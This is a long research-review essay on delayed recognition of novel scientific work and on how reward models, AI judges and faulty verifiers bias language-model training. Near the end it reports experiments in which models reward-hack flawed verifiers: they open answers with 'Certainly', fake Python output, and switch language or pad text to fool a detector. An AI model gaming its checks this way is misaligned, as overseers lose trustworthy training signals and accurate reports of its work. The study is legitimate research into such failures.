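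Nothing obvious distinguishes the neglected papers that deserve attention. Bornmann and colleagues compared features such as length across papers recognised late, papers that drew an early burst of citations, and a random sample, and concluded that delayed recognition seems to be unpredictable. Miura and colleagues likewise could not use how unusual the combination of fields was to predict which citation would bring a neglected paper to attention.

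Scientists can also know two papers well and overlook a connection between them. Zhao and colleagues searched 940 million pairs of papers for those that authors had started citing together only after at least ten years. They found 1,196 such pairs, involving 1,267 different papers. Only 128 of those papers were sleeping beauties themselves, so a search for individual sleeping beauties would have missed most of these connections.

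### Short citation windows and novel work

Even a delay of a few years can matter if citations are counted too early. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied this in *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), using papers from 2001. They called a paper novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher the less the two journals had in common. According to their VoxEU summary, 11% of about a million papers had at least one new pair. They called the highest-scoring 1% in each field highly novel.

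Over 14 years, a highly novel paper had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in its field than a comparable paper with no new pairs. That would raise a 1% chance to about 1.4%, so even a highly novel paper was very unlikely to reach the top 1%. With less than three years of citations counted, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in that group. Their advantage appeared in the fourth year and kept growing. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show any clear advantage. An evaluator who judged these papers by their first two years of citations would have undervalued the highly novel ones, which had better long-term prospects.

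When the researchers also separated citations by field, they found that novel papers were unusually successful in other fields but not in their own. A reviewer usually comes from the paper's own field, and may correctly judge that colleagues will have little use for the work while missing its value to other fields. This fits Ke's finding that most late citations to the papers that went unrecognised longest came from other fields.

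Novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals. For highly novel papers, the journal's impact factor was 18% lower than for comparable papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues found in their 49-journal study that novel manuscripts had a better chance of acceptance, but they measured novelty differently and compared manuscripts sent to the same journal. The two results could both be true if researchers tend to send novel papers to less prominent journals.

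Novelty alone may not explain delayed recognition. Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, used 34 million papers to map which scientific concepts had appeared together. They looked for papers that made a new link between concepts, closing a loop whose middle was still unexplored. In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a small case of the Hamiltonian path problem, which involves finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. Earlier work had connected DNA computing to this problem only indirectly, through DNA sequencing, image processing and Boolean circuits. Adleman's direct link closed the loop. In 1997 other researchers began to fill it in by connecting DNA computing to Boolean circuits.

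Only 0.84% of papers opened such a gap. These papers received fewer citations than other papers in the first five years but more over twenty, and their odds of reaching the most cited 1% of their field and year were 57% higher than those of papers with no new link. Papers that made a new link without opening a gap had no such advantage in the main analysis. So it may be mainly work that gives others something new to explore that starts slowly. The value of such work depends on what others do next, and Kedrick and colleagues suggest that it may emerge only as researchers develop the tools to explore the new territory.

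### Missed importance and later importance

The main objection to treating sleeping beauties as evaluators' mistakes is that the papers may not have been significant when they were published. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) points out that the sleeping beauties it discusses described physical systems that experimenters of the time could not study. Philip Wallace calculated the behaviour of electrons in a single layer of graphite in 1947, more than fifty years before anyone isolated one. Rolf Landauer explained in 1957 how electrons would move through very small, cold and clean circuits, which experimenters began to build in the 1980s. Physicists who ignored these papers in 1960 lost little. If significance is how much a work changes what others can know or do, the papers had little significance then.

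Sleepers in physics sometimes share a subject, which supports the objection. Five of the nine highest-ranked sleepers in American Physical Society journals were published between 1951 and 1960 and deal with double exchange, a mechanism by which electrons hop between neighbouring ions in magnetic crystals. Physics Today traces their revival to 1994, when a team at Siemens reported that magnetic fields greatly changed the electrical resistance of such a crystal. If readers had merely overlooked one good paper, they would probably have cited others on the same subject in the meantime. Instead, they neglected the whole subject until there was a new use for it.

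Some papers become important for reasons that have little to do with their subject. In 1977 Wayne Zachary described how a karate club split in two, and recorded which members were friends. According to Ke and colleagues, the paper went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its friendship data as a standard test for methods that find groups in a network. The anthropologists who overlooked the paper in 1977 had not misjudged its value to anthropology.

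A few awakenings may be accidents. *A mathematical theory of citing* presents a simulation in which scientists cite papers at random. No simulated paper was better than any other, yet one slept for ten years and then drew more and more citations. Chance could plausibly explain some short sleeps. It is a less plausible explanation for the longest, which far exceeded those produced by the two models that Ke and colleagues tested, although they did not test this random-citing model.

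However, the objection does not apply to every case, and it may explain only part of a delay. New findings about electrical forces made Polanyi's theory seem impossible in 1916. In the 1930s quantum mechanics explained the forces between molecules differently, which removed the reason for rejecting the theory. But scientists had dismissed it so thoroughly that, according to Stent, others had to rediscover it in the 1950s. The wait was reasonable until the 1930s, but the remaining twenty years or so were a failure to recognise correct work. A lack of equipment also does not fully explain the delay in testing the argument of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. In 1964 John Bell worked out how experiments could test the issue they had raised, using mathematics already available in 1935.

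Telling whether readers missed a paper's importance or the paper only became important later requires finding the earliest date at which somebody could have used it. Any neglect after that date is a missed opportunity. For the graphite oxide recipe, the date is probably in the early 2000s, so the field missed very little. For Pearson's paper, it is no later than Hotelling's work in the 1930s.

Independent rediscovery is good evidence of the date by which a result had become useful, because people who rediscover a result evidently have a use for it. *Re-inventing Willis* lists many examples from the mathematics of growth and chance. Different authors worked out the branching process, which describes how a family name spreads or dies out, in the 1840s, the 1870s, the 1920s and several more times by 1944. For Romans's supergravity paper, Polchinski's rediscovery shows that physicists could use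 the idea in 1995, but not that they could have used it in 1986.

Patents can provide similar evidence. Van Raan and Winnink found that a rapidly growing share of medical sleepers were cited in patents before scientists noticed them. The work may already have had a practical use by then. Each case needs checking, because a patent can cite a paper merely as background. There may be many such cases, since van Raan judged more than half of the sleepers in physics, chemistry and engineering to be oriented towards applications.

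Unlike citation counts, letters, reviews and symposium volumes can show why readers passed over a paper. Avery's readers gave a specific but false reason, and Polanyi's critics also gave theirs. If a paper's contemporaries left no sign of having read it, they may have overlooked it by chance without ever judging the work.

None of the large counts separates sleepers in this way, so the share that were really misjudged is unknown. A historian could draw 200 papers at random from the thousands already identified and work out when each could first have been useful. This would be slow, but it would take far less work than searching for the few important papers among the millions still unrecognised.

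## What reward models and AI judges prefer

A reward model learns from people's choices, so it can inherit their preference for the familiar. Citation records show this preference only indirectly and after many years. Preference data allow a more direct test because they contain thousands of pairs of answers that people rated equally correct but not always equally helpful.

### Typicality bias

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use typicality bias to explain mode collapse, the tendency of trained chatbots to give nearly the same answer every time. In one example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time. They cite findings from psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better.

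To put this into a formula, they need a measure of how familiar a text is. They use a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict existing text. It gives a high probability to text that resembles what people usually write. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives to answer $y$, the reward learned from human choices is

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

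where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bias. (The full version has an error term that is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it makes no difference here.) If $\alpha$ is positive, the more common of two equally good answers gets the higher reward. Because of the logarithm, an answer that is ten times rarer loses about $2.3\alpha$, and one that is a hundred times rarer loses $4.6\alpha$.

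Even a reward model that predicted human choices perfectly would reproduce this bias, because the bias is in those choices.

### How training sharpens the preference

Training usually balances high reward against staying close to the base model. For a single prompt, it maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$. The second sum, called the KL divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts.

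At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ to be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The last step is to insert the biased reward. The term $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, divided by $\beta$ and put in the exponent, becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, so

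$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the base model gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The factor for true quality is the same for both, so it cancels. Without any bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, the odds become 16 to 1, and the second answer appears about 6% of the time. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the second answer appears about 0.1% of the time, although no rater thought it was less correct or less useful.

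By the same formula, training makes the second answer more common only if its true quality exceeds the first's by more than $\alpha \log 4$, or about $1.4\alpha$. If its advantage is smaller, training makes it rarer, even though it is the better answer. A better answer that was a million times rarer than the usual one would need an advantage of about $13.8\alpha$. An answer that departs from what people usually write therefore has to be much better than the usual one just to stay as common as it was.

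### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues estimated the weight $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5.

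Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of such choices, the chance of preferring one answer over another is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in reward. With these weights, people would prefer an answer that is one unit more typical about 64% to 66% of the time. But these weights can't go straight into the formula for $\gamma$, because the researchers fitted them to log-probabilities per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The estimates are good evidence that the weight is positive, but they don't show how much a given training run will sharpen a model's answers.

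Raters may also have found the more typical of two equally correct answers more helpful because it was clearer or better organised, which would not be bias. But the correctness ratings came from people too, so if raters wrongly marked down unfamiliar answers, matching the pairs on correctness would have hidden part of the bias.

Typicality bias is probably only one cause of repetitive answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research by Hamilton and Mimno that traced recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. It also cites a finding that training on example answers preserved diversity while training on preferences reduced it. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that in some model families the biggest loss of diversity comes from training on examples,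 and that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to imitate.

After training, models can still produce many of the unusual answers, but they rarely do when asked for just one. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. This recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

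### Hypotheses rated by thousands of scientists

Helpfulness ratings mostly concern everyday requests, but *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on research ideas. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a language model to extract each paper's problem and its authors' hypotheses. Given only the problem and its background, 26 language models then proposed their own hypotheses. Each participating author rated five of these on a nine-point scale for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. After exclusions, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained.

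Three AI judges scored the same hypotheses with the same instructions. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but the judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the judges to use extreme scores widened the spread only slightly.

The judges also scored the AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave them 7.30 on average against 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 against 4.36. Bao and colleagues say no expert evidence in their study supports this preference. The survey doesn't refute it either, because the scientists rated only AI hypotheses and never scored their own. Authors may also choose hypotheses they expect to be true, which could make them less surprising.

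Another test measured how often each method picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated higher, using 5,000 pairs in which the same scientist had rated both hypotheses. The methods included three general-purpose reward models from the top of RewardBench, a standard ranking of such models.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general-purpose reward models | 47–51% | 50–53% | 51–55% |
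| Three AI judges, scoring each idea separately | 30–43% | 36–41% | 43–55% |
| The same judges, comparing two ideas directly | 53–61% | 56–59% | 60–61% |
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The judges that scored ideas separately did worse, largely because they often gave both ideas scores too close to identify a clear winner. Comparing the two ideas directly helped, but the judges' choices shifted when the researchers put the question in a logically equivalent form. The general-purpose reward models' scores gave almost no indication of which ideas scientists would find novel.

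The last row of the table is more encouraging because it shows that a model can learn some of what experts look for. Bao and colleagues point out that their trained models outdid human reviewers, who agreed on which of two conference papers was better only 61% of the time. This comparison favors the models, because they predicted a single scientist's ratings of ideas, while the reviewers were different people judging whole papers.

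A model trained on experts can also learn their caution. In the survey, each extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness to pursue a hypothesis, compared with 0.12 for novelty. Scientists were also more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own. Nägeli's preference for hawkweeds over peas reflected the taste of his time, and Bao and colleagues warn that their reward models capture current taste and will need recalibration as fields change.

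All participants knew the hypotheses came from AI, which may have lowered their ratings. The AI judges were models from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Research questions that judges liked and experts did not

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared human and AI ideas directly, using newer judges. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, draws on 746 well-cited computer science papers. A language model reconstructed the research questions that each paper addressed, 1,434 in total. Six models then read the earlier work behind each question and proposed five new ones. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

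For 50 of these cases, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. They judged only which question was less obvious.

| Evaluator | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred the AI question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

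The judges' figures exaggerate their preference for AI questions. A judge counted as preferring the AI if it scored any of the five AI questions higher than the authors' single question. If a judge ranked six equally good questions at random, without ties, at least one of the AI's five would rank above the authors' question 83% of the time. So the judges may have had little real preference for the AI's questions and been poor at telling the questions apart. The experts' preference does not have this problem, because they saw only one AI question, which was supposed to be the best of five.

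A bias towards AI wording is also an unlikely explanation, because a language model, Gemini, had also worded the authors' questions. The judges may instead have recognised the authors' questions, since the papers appeared from 2025 onwards and could have been in their training data. A model may rate a question as obvious if it has already seen the answer.

The experts complained that many AI questions were narrow and stayed too close to one earlier paper. The judges agreed when asked directly, rating the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of cases. So the judges could detect narrowness, but their novelty scores did not reflect it. In a follow-up, the researchers changed Gemini's instructions so that it wrote broader questions. Gemini's average originality rating of its own questions then fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. The experts still preferred the authors' questions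 most of the time.

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that what experts call non-obviousness is closely related to breadth, but the agreement they report is weaker evidence than it looks. The first expert's choices matched the judges' breadth ratings in 72% and 76% of cases. But both the expert and the judges nearly always favoured the authors' question, so they would have agreed in about 65% and 71% of cases even if their choices had been unrelated. The second expert agreed with the judges no more often than expected by chance.

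### AI scores and later citations

AI judges look better when they are measured against what later happened to a paper. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, assembled about 28,000 papers with public reviews and had nine openly available language models score them. The AI scores correlated weakly with the human scores. When five of the models judged papers by title, keywords and abstract, the highest correlation was 0.15.

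For papers with citation records, however, the scores of one model, gpt-oss-120b, correlated at 0.21 with citations over five years, compared with 0.14 for human reviewers. The model was also slightly better at identifying the most cited 1% of papers in a field. Given one such paper and one other, it would rank the highly cited paper higher 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the human reviewers and 53% for a second model.

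This lead may not reflect better judgment. Papers with five-year citation counts are at least five years old, and gpt-oss-120b came out in 2025, so its training data may have included the papers and later work that cited and praised them. The human reviewers had only the manuscript. The lead may also be partly luck, since the researchers tried nine models and this was the best. A later test used 339 papers from the same set for this model and 976 for another. With samples of those sizes, two correlations can easily differ by 0.07 by chance.

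The same model also gave lower scores to disruptive papers, which later authors cite in place of earlier work. The correlation between its scores and disruption was −0.21, compared with −0.09 for human reviewers. AI scores also rose slightly with the conventionality of a paper's references, while human scores fell slightly. A judge with a typicality bias would be expected to produce this pattern. Such a judge can still predict citations moderately well, because many highly cited papers extend an established line of research.

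Memory could have affected this result too, but it should have helped the model recognise disruptive papers that had become famous. Memory is therefore a less likely explanation for this result than for the success with citations, though this result comes from the same modest sample and is strongest in one model. Huang's study of ICLR papers, which measured disruption differently, found that human review scores were unrelated to disruption.

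### High scores can hide poor ranking

Akella and colleagues report that the models inflated scores by 3 to 5 points on a ten-point scale, but their error figures suggest somewhat less. When the models had the full text, their scores differed from the human ones by an average of 2.1 to 3.4 points in either direction, so the average inflation can't have been larger than that. Weak papers received most of the inflation. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.2 points for papers that humans had scored 3 or lower, but about one point or less for those they had scored 7 or higher.

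AI judges seldom give good papers a low score, but a judge that gives 8 to both a breakthrough and a routine result has still missed the importance of the breakthrough. When a funder can support only 10 of 1,000 proposals, a high score helps a proposal only if nearly all the others score lower. If the ranking is unrelated to importance, the most important proposal has a 1% chance of being funded, whether the average score is 3 or 8.

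Group Relative Policy Optimization trains a model on how each answer's score compares with the others in its group, so adding three points to every score changes nothing, and tiny differences can matter as much as large ones. If a judge gives four answers 8.1, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.0, their advantages are the same as if the scores had been 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the first answer got its extra tenth of a point for familiar wording, and one of the others contained a new idea, training would make the new idea less likely.

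A fair evaluator who was very unsure would keep scores in a narrow range near the true average and report low confidence. These models' scores were also in a narrow range, but well above the human average, and the models typically rated their confidence at 8 or 9 out of 10, even when their scores were far from those of the human reviewers.

Score inflation is fairly easy to reduce. When Akella and colleagues gave two models explicit guidance on how to use the scale and more time to reason, the average error fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points for one and from 2.8 to 1.8 for the other. But they say this did not improve the models' alignment with human judgment. A developer who sees the average score fall to a realistic level may therefore think the judge has improved when it still ranks papers as poorly as before.

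Information about the author can also distort the ranking. In *Prestige over merit* (2026), Howell, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, review ten published papers under invented author names. They attributed the same texts sometimes to Harvard or Stanford and sometimes to a less prestigious public university in the same state. In all three fields tested, the model gave the texts lower quality scores when they carried the less prestigious affiliation. The effects on recommendations to reject were smaller, and most were not significant under stricter statistical tests. An AI judge familiar with Weber's work could still have marked Heegner down for having no university affiliation. Removing the author's name and affiliation would prevent this, but it would not prevent a preference for familiar ideas.

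### Novelty, significance and what counts as proof

Most of these studies ask judges about novelty, perhaps because a judge can look for evidence of it in earlier papers. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviewers with five AI reviewing systems on 1,000 machine learning papers. For each comment about novelty in a review, a program retrieved earlier papers, and a language model scored how well they supported the comment.

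Among both human and AI reviewers, comments that a paper was not novel, or only somewhat novel, had much stronger support than comments that it was novel. Loc and colleagues suggest that critics naturally cite earlier work, while reviewers who agree with the authors feel little need to. Novelty is also harder to prove than a lack of novelty. One earlier paper with the same idea is enough to rule it out, but a search that finds no such paper may have missed one.

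A reviewer who must document every judgment can therefore defend criticism more easily than praise. Even so, not all the AI reviewers were harsh. SEA, the system with the best-supported comments, described contributions as novel in 79% of its comments on novelty, compared with 59% for human reviewers.

Importance is even harder to document at the time of review, because the best evidence for it is in later papers. A reader in 1952 who suspected that Heegner's method for congruent numbers would start a new field could not have cited Gross and Zagier's theorem of 1983. Another reader could have called the method a curiosity without having to prove it, since most correct results do not start new fields.

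Reviewers' ratings don't clearly separate novelty from significance either. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to give each paper one rating for "technical novelty and significance" and another for empirical novelty and significance. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) selected 200 papers whose reviewers agreed on an extremely high or low technical rating, and 200 the same way by empirical rating. The rating matched the accept-or-reject decision for 93.5% of papers in the technical group and 97% in the empirical group. The ratings may therefore have reflected reviewers' overall opinion of a paper more than its novelty or significance.

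An AI judge can match such ratings without assessing novelty. RAG-Novelty is meant to compare a paper with related earlier work, and its scores correlated at 0.69 with the technical ratings. When Liu and Zhai replaced the related work with that of another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. The system was evidently responding to the title and abstract. It also failed to detect an exact copy of the paper it was judging when the earlier work included one.

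Liu and Zhai also found that the correlation disappeared among accepted papers, and they took this as a sign that the system detects only general quality. This evidence is weaker because nearly all the accepted papers had high ratings, and a narrow range of ratings shrinks a correlation, as with the NeurIPS scores.

| Study | What the AI judged | Standard of comparison | Test of significance |
|---|---|---|---|
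| Bao and colleagues | Novelty, feasibility and probability of hypotheses | Scientists' ratings | None |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Originality, non-obviousness and gap addressing of research questions | Two experts, on non-obviousness only | None |
| Loc and colleagues | Novelty and flaws of papers | Earlier papers, and flaws confirmed by a language model | None |
| Liu and Zhai | Novelty of papers | Reviewers' ratings, and altered sets of earlier papers | Combined with novelty |
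| Akella and colleagues | Overall merit of papers | Human scores, citations and disruption | Indirect |

Only the study by Akella and colleagues compares AI scores with anything that happened after publication, and those were general review scores, not estimates of importance. In none of the five studies was an AI judge's estimate of how much a piece of work would change what others could do checked against what others did. A judge trained on citations would come closer to estimating importance, but would have the same faults as citation counts. The evidence that current judges rank ideas poorly is therefore mainly about novelty. They plausibly fail to recognise importance too, but this is largely untested.

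## What happens in training when correct answers go unrewarded

A language model in training gets one score per answer and can't submit the answer elsewhere, as the author of a rejected paper can. The score also changes how likely the model is to write such an answer again. Researchers have studied wrongful rejections in training mostly with verifiers for mathematics and code, because in those fields they can check afterwards which rejected answers were correct. Their results therefore concern verifiers that fail to recognize correct answers, and applying them to evaluators who miss an answer's importance requires further assumptions.

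### One rejected answer in a group of eight

Suppose a model in training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) writes eight answers to one question. Three are correct, and the verifier accepts them. One is correct but unusual, and the verifier rejects it. Four are wrong, and the verifier rejects those too. The rewards are then three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. By the formula given earlier, the two possible advantages are

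$$\frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx +1.29 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77$$

| Answers | Advantage with a perfect verifier | Advantage with this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct and usual | +1 | +1.29 |
| One correct but unusual | +1 | −0.77 |
| Four wrong | −1 | −0.77 |

Training makes the unusual correct answer less likely, exactly as it does each wrong one. The grading mistake also distorts the other seven scores, so training reinforces the usual correct answers more than it should and penalizes the wrong answers too little.

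If the unusual answer had been the only correct one, all eight rewards would have been 0, so every advantage would also have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from that question. This is most likely on hard questions, which the model rarely answers correctly.

### Random rejections

A verifier that makes mistakes at random does less harm, because it usually rewards the same kind of answer the next time. Suppose it rejects correct answers at one fixed rate and accepts wrong ones at another. A correct answer then earns 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The difference is

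$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that this factor scales the learning signal. The average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the group of eight, the verifier rejected one of four correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.75 and the gap is 0.75/0.484, or about 1.55. A perfect verifier would have produced a gap of 2. Correct answers still have a higher average advantage than wrong ones, although the rejected correct answer has the same advantage as the wrong answers.

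If $J$ is positive, the model learns, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If $J$ is zero, it drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model on Python programming problems while flipping the verifier's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

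| Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved even when the verifier rejected 70% of its correct programs, but by only 3.2 points instead of 8.0. Rad and colleagues argue that this kind of noise affects how fast the model learns but not the level it eventually reaches. They acknowledge that their runs were too short to confirm this. Their theory also makes an exception for training with the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, which settles at a level that depends on $J$, so longer training would not close the gap.

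Results vary more in other experiments. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier error. In one, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a standard mathematics test after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training. A Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test even from random rewards. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence that models tolerate noisy verifiers is largely about Qwen models.

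### Errors that hit the same answers every time

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A systematic error depends on a property of the question or answer, such as its format, so it recurs on the same kind of answer.

Suppose a verifier rejects 97% of unusual correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. Wrong answers then receive a higher average reward (0.05) than unusual correct ones (0.03), so $J$ among unusual answers is −0.02.

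This would not show up in the verifier's overall figures. If one correct answer in ten is unusual, and the verifier rejects 1% of the other correct answers, its overall false-negative rate is 10.6% and its overall $J$ is 0.84, which is better than that of the second-best verifier in the Python experiment.

When a question has both a usual and an unusual correct answer, the usual one earns 0.99 and training favours it. The model still gets the question right but stops using the unusual approach, a loss that no test of accuracy would show. When every correct answer is unusual, training slowly moves the model towards wrong answers.

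### Correct answers that checkers reject

The 97% figure is invented, but wrongful rejections are common. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. They checked the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used program that compares a final answer with a reference, and it rejected about 226,000. Two other language models re-examined the rejected answers and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and found only one that was wrong.

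The figure is a share of the model's rejected responses, although the abstract describes it as a share of all responses. The model wrote about a million answers, so the program wrongly rejected fewer than 9% of them. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as when one gives an interval and the other an inequality.

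Xu and colleagues also trained two models with this verifier on 5,000 hard problems. It wrongly rejected about 20% of the answers on average. Early in training, it found no correct answer in the group for 50% of the problems, while the language models that checked its work found none for 35%. In the 15% of problems that made up the difference, the model had produced a correct answer but learned nothing from it.

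TinyV is a small language model that rechecks every answer Prime Verifier rejects. Adding it raised the average score on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the other. Much of this gain came from one test, which the researchers had built from problems with hard-to-check answers. The two models gained 10.0 and 6.4 points on that test, but an average of only 0.2 and 1.6 points on the three standard tests. However, the researchers graded the standard tests with Prime Verifier, so those scores would not count any additional correct answers written in forms that it rejects.

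Tests for computer code can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, each reviewed by three experts before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks, and in 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details that the task did not require. One task was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. Its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so a working solution that used another name failed.

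OpenAI had recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after finding that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that some of the faults let incomplete solutions pass, so not all of them caused wrongful rejections. It explains that programmers wrote many of the tests to check one particular change to a project, and the benchmark then applied them to every possible solution. The audits show that tests built around one known solution can reject other good ones, even after expert review, but they don't show what such tests do in training, because both benchmarks measure finished models.

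### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied how systematic verifier errors affect training, using a task they could check perfectly, adding and subtracting long decimals. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps each, and built one fault at a time into the verifier. Some faults made the verifier reject correct answers that contained, or lacked, a common piece of typesetting code for formulas. Others made it accept any answer that contained a certain word.

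| Fault in the verifier | Qwen's final score | OLMo's final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

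The wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning. The models first dropped whatever the verifier was rejecting and then learned arithmetic almost as usual. OLMo still finished about nine points short in one of these runs, and 500 steps are too few to tell whether it would have caught up.

Rewarding wrong answers did far more damage. When "Certainly" triggered the reward, the models learned to begin with the word. Nearly every answer then earned full marks, and progress plateaued. When "python" triggered it, the models wrote imitation code, made up its output, and collapsed. A phrase's effect depended mainly on how common it was initially and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same broad pattern of delay, plateau and collapse.

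In the most extreme test of wrongful rejection, the verifier rewarded correct answers only if they were not in English. It rejected nearly every correct answer at first, but both models began earning rewards, Qwen by switching to Chinese and OLMo by inserting repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Their arithmetic then improved. So even a verifier that initially rejects almost every correct answer may only delay training, provided the model can produce some form of answer that the verifier accepts.

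Each training step used 256 answers. If one answer in a thousand is correct and in an acceptable form, one will turn up about every four steps, and training can build on it. If only one in a million is, 500 steps will probably pass without such an answer. Egashira and colleagues add that if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, the model has nothing to learn from there, and at best its performance in that area stays the same.

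### Correct answers in angle brackets

The faults in real verifiers can be harder to spot. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) studied exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it is written exactly like the reference. They gave three models the same 80 mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, and collected eight answers to each. For one model, Qwen3-8B, exact matching rejected 64.2% of the correct answers in Japanese, compared with 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese.

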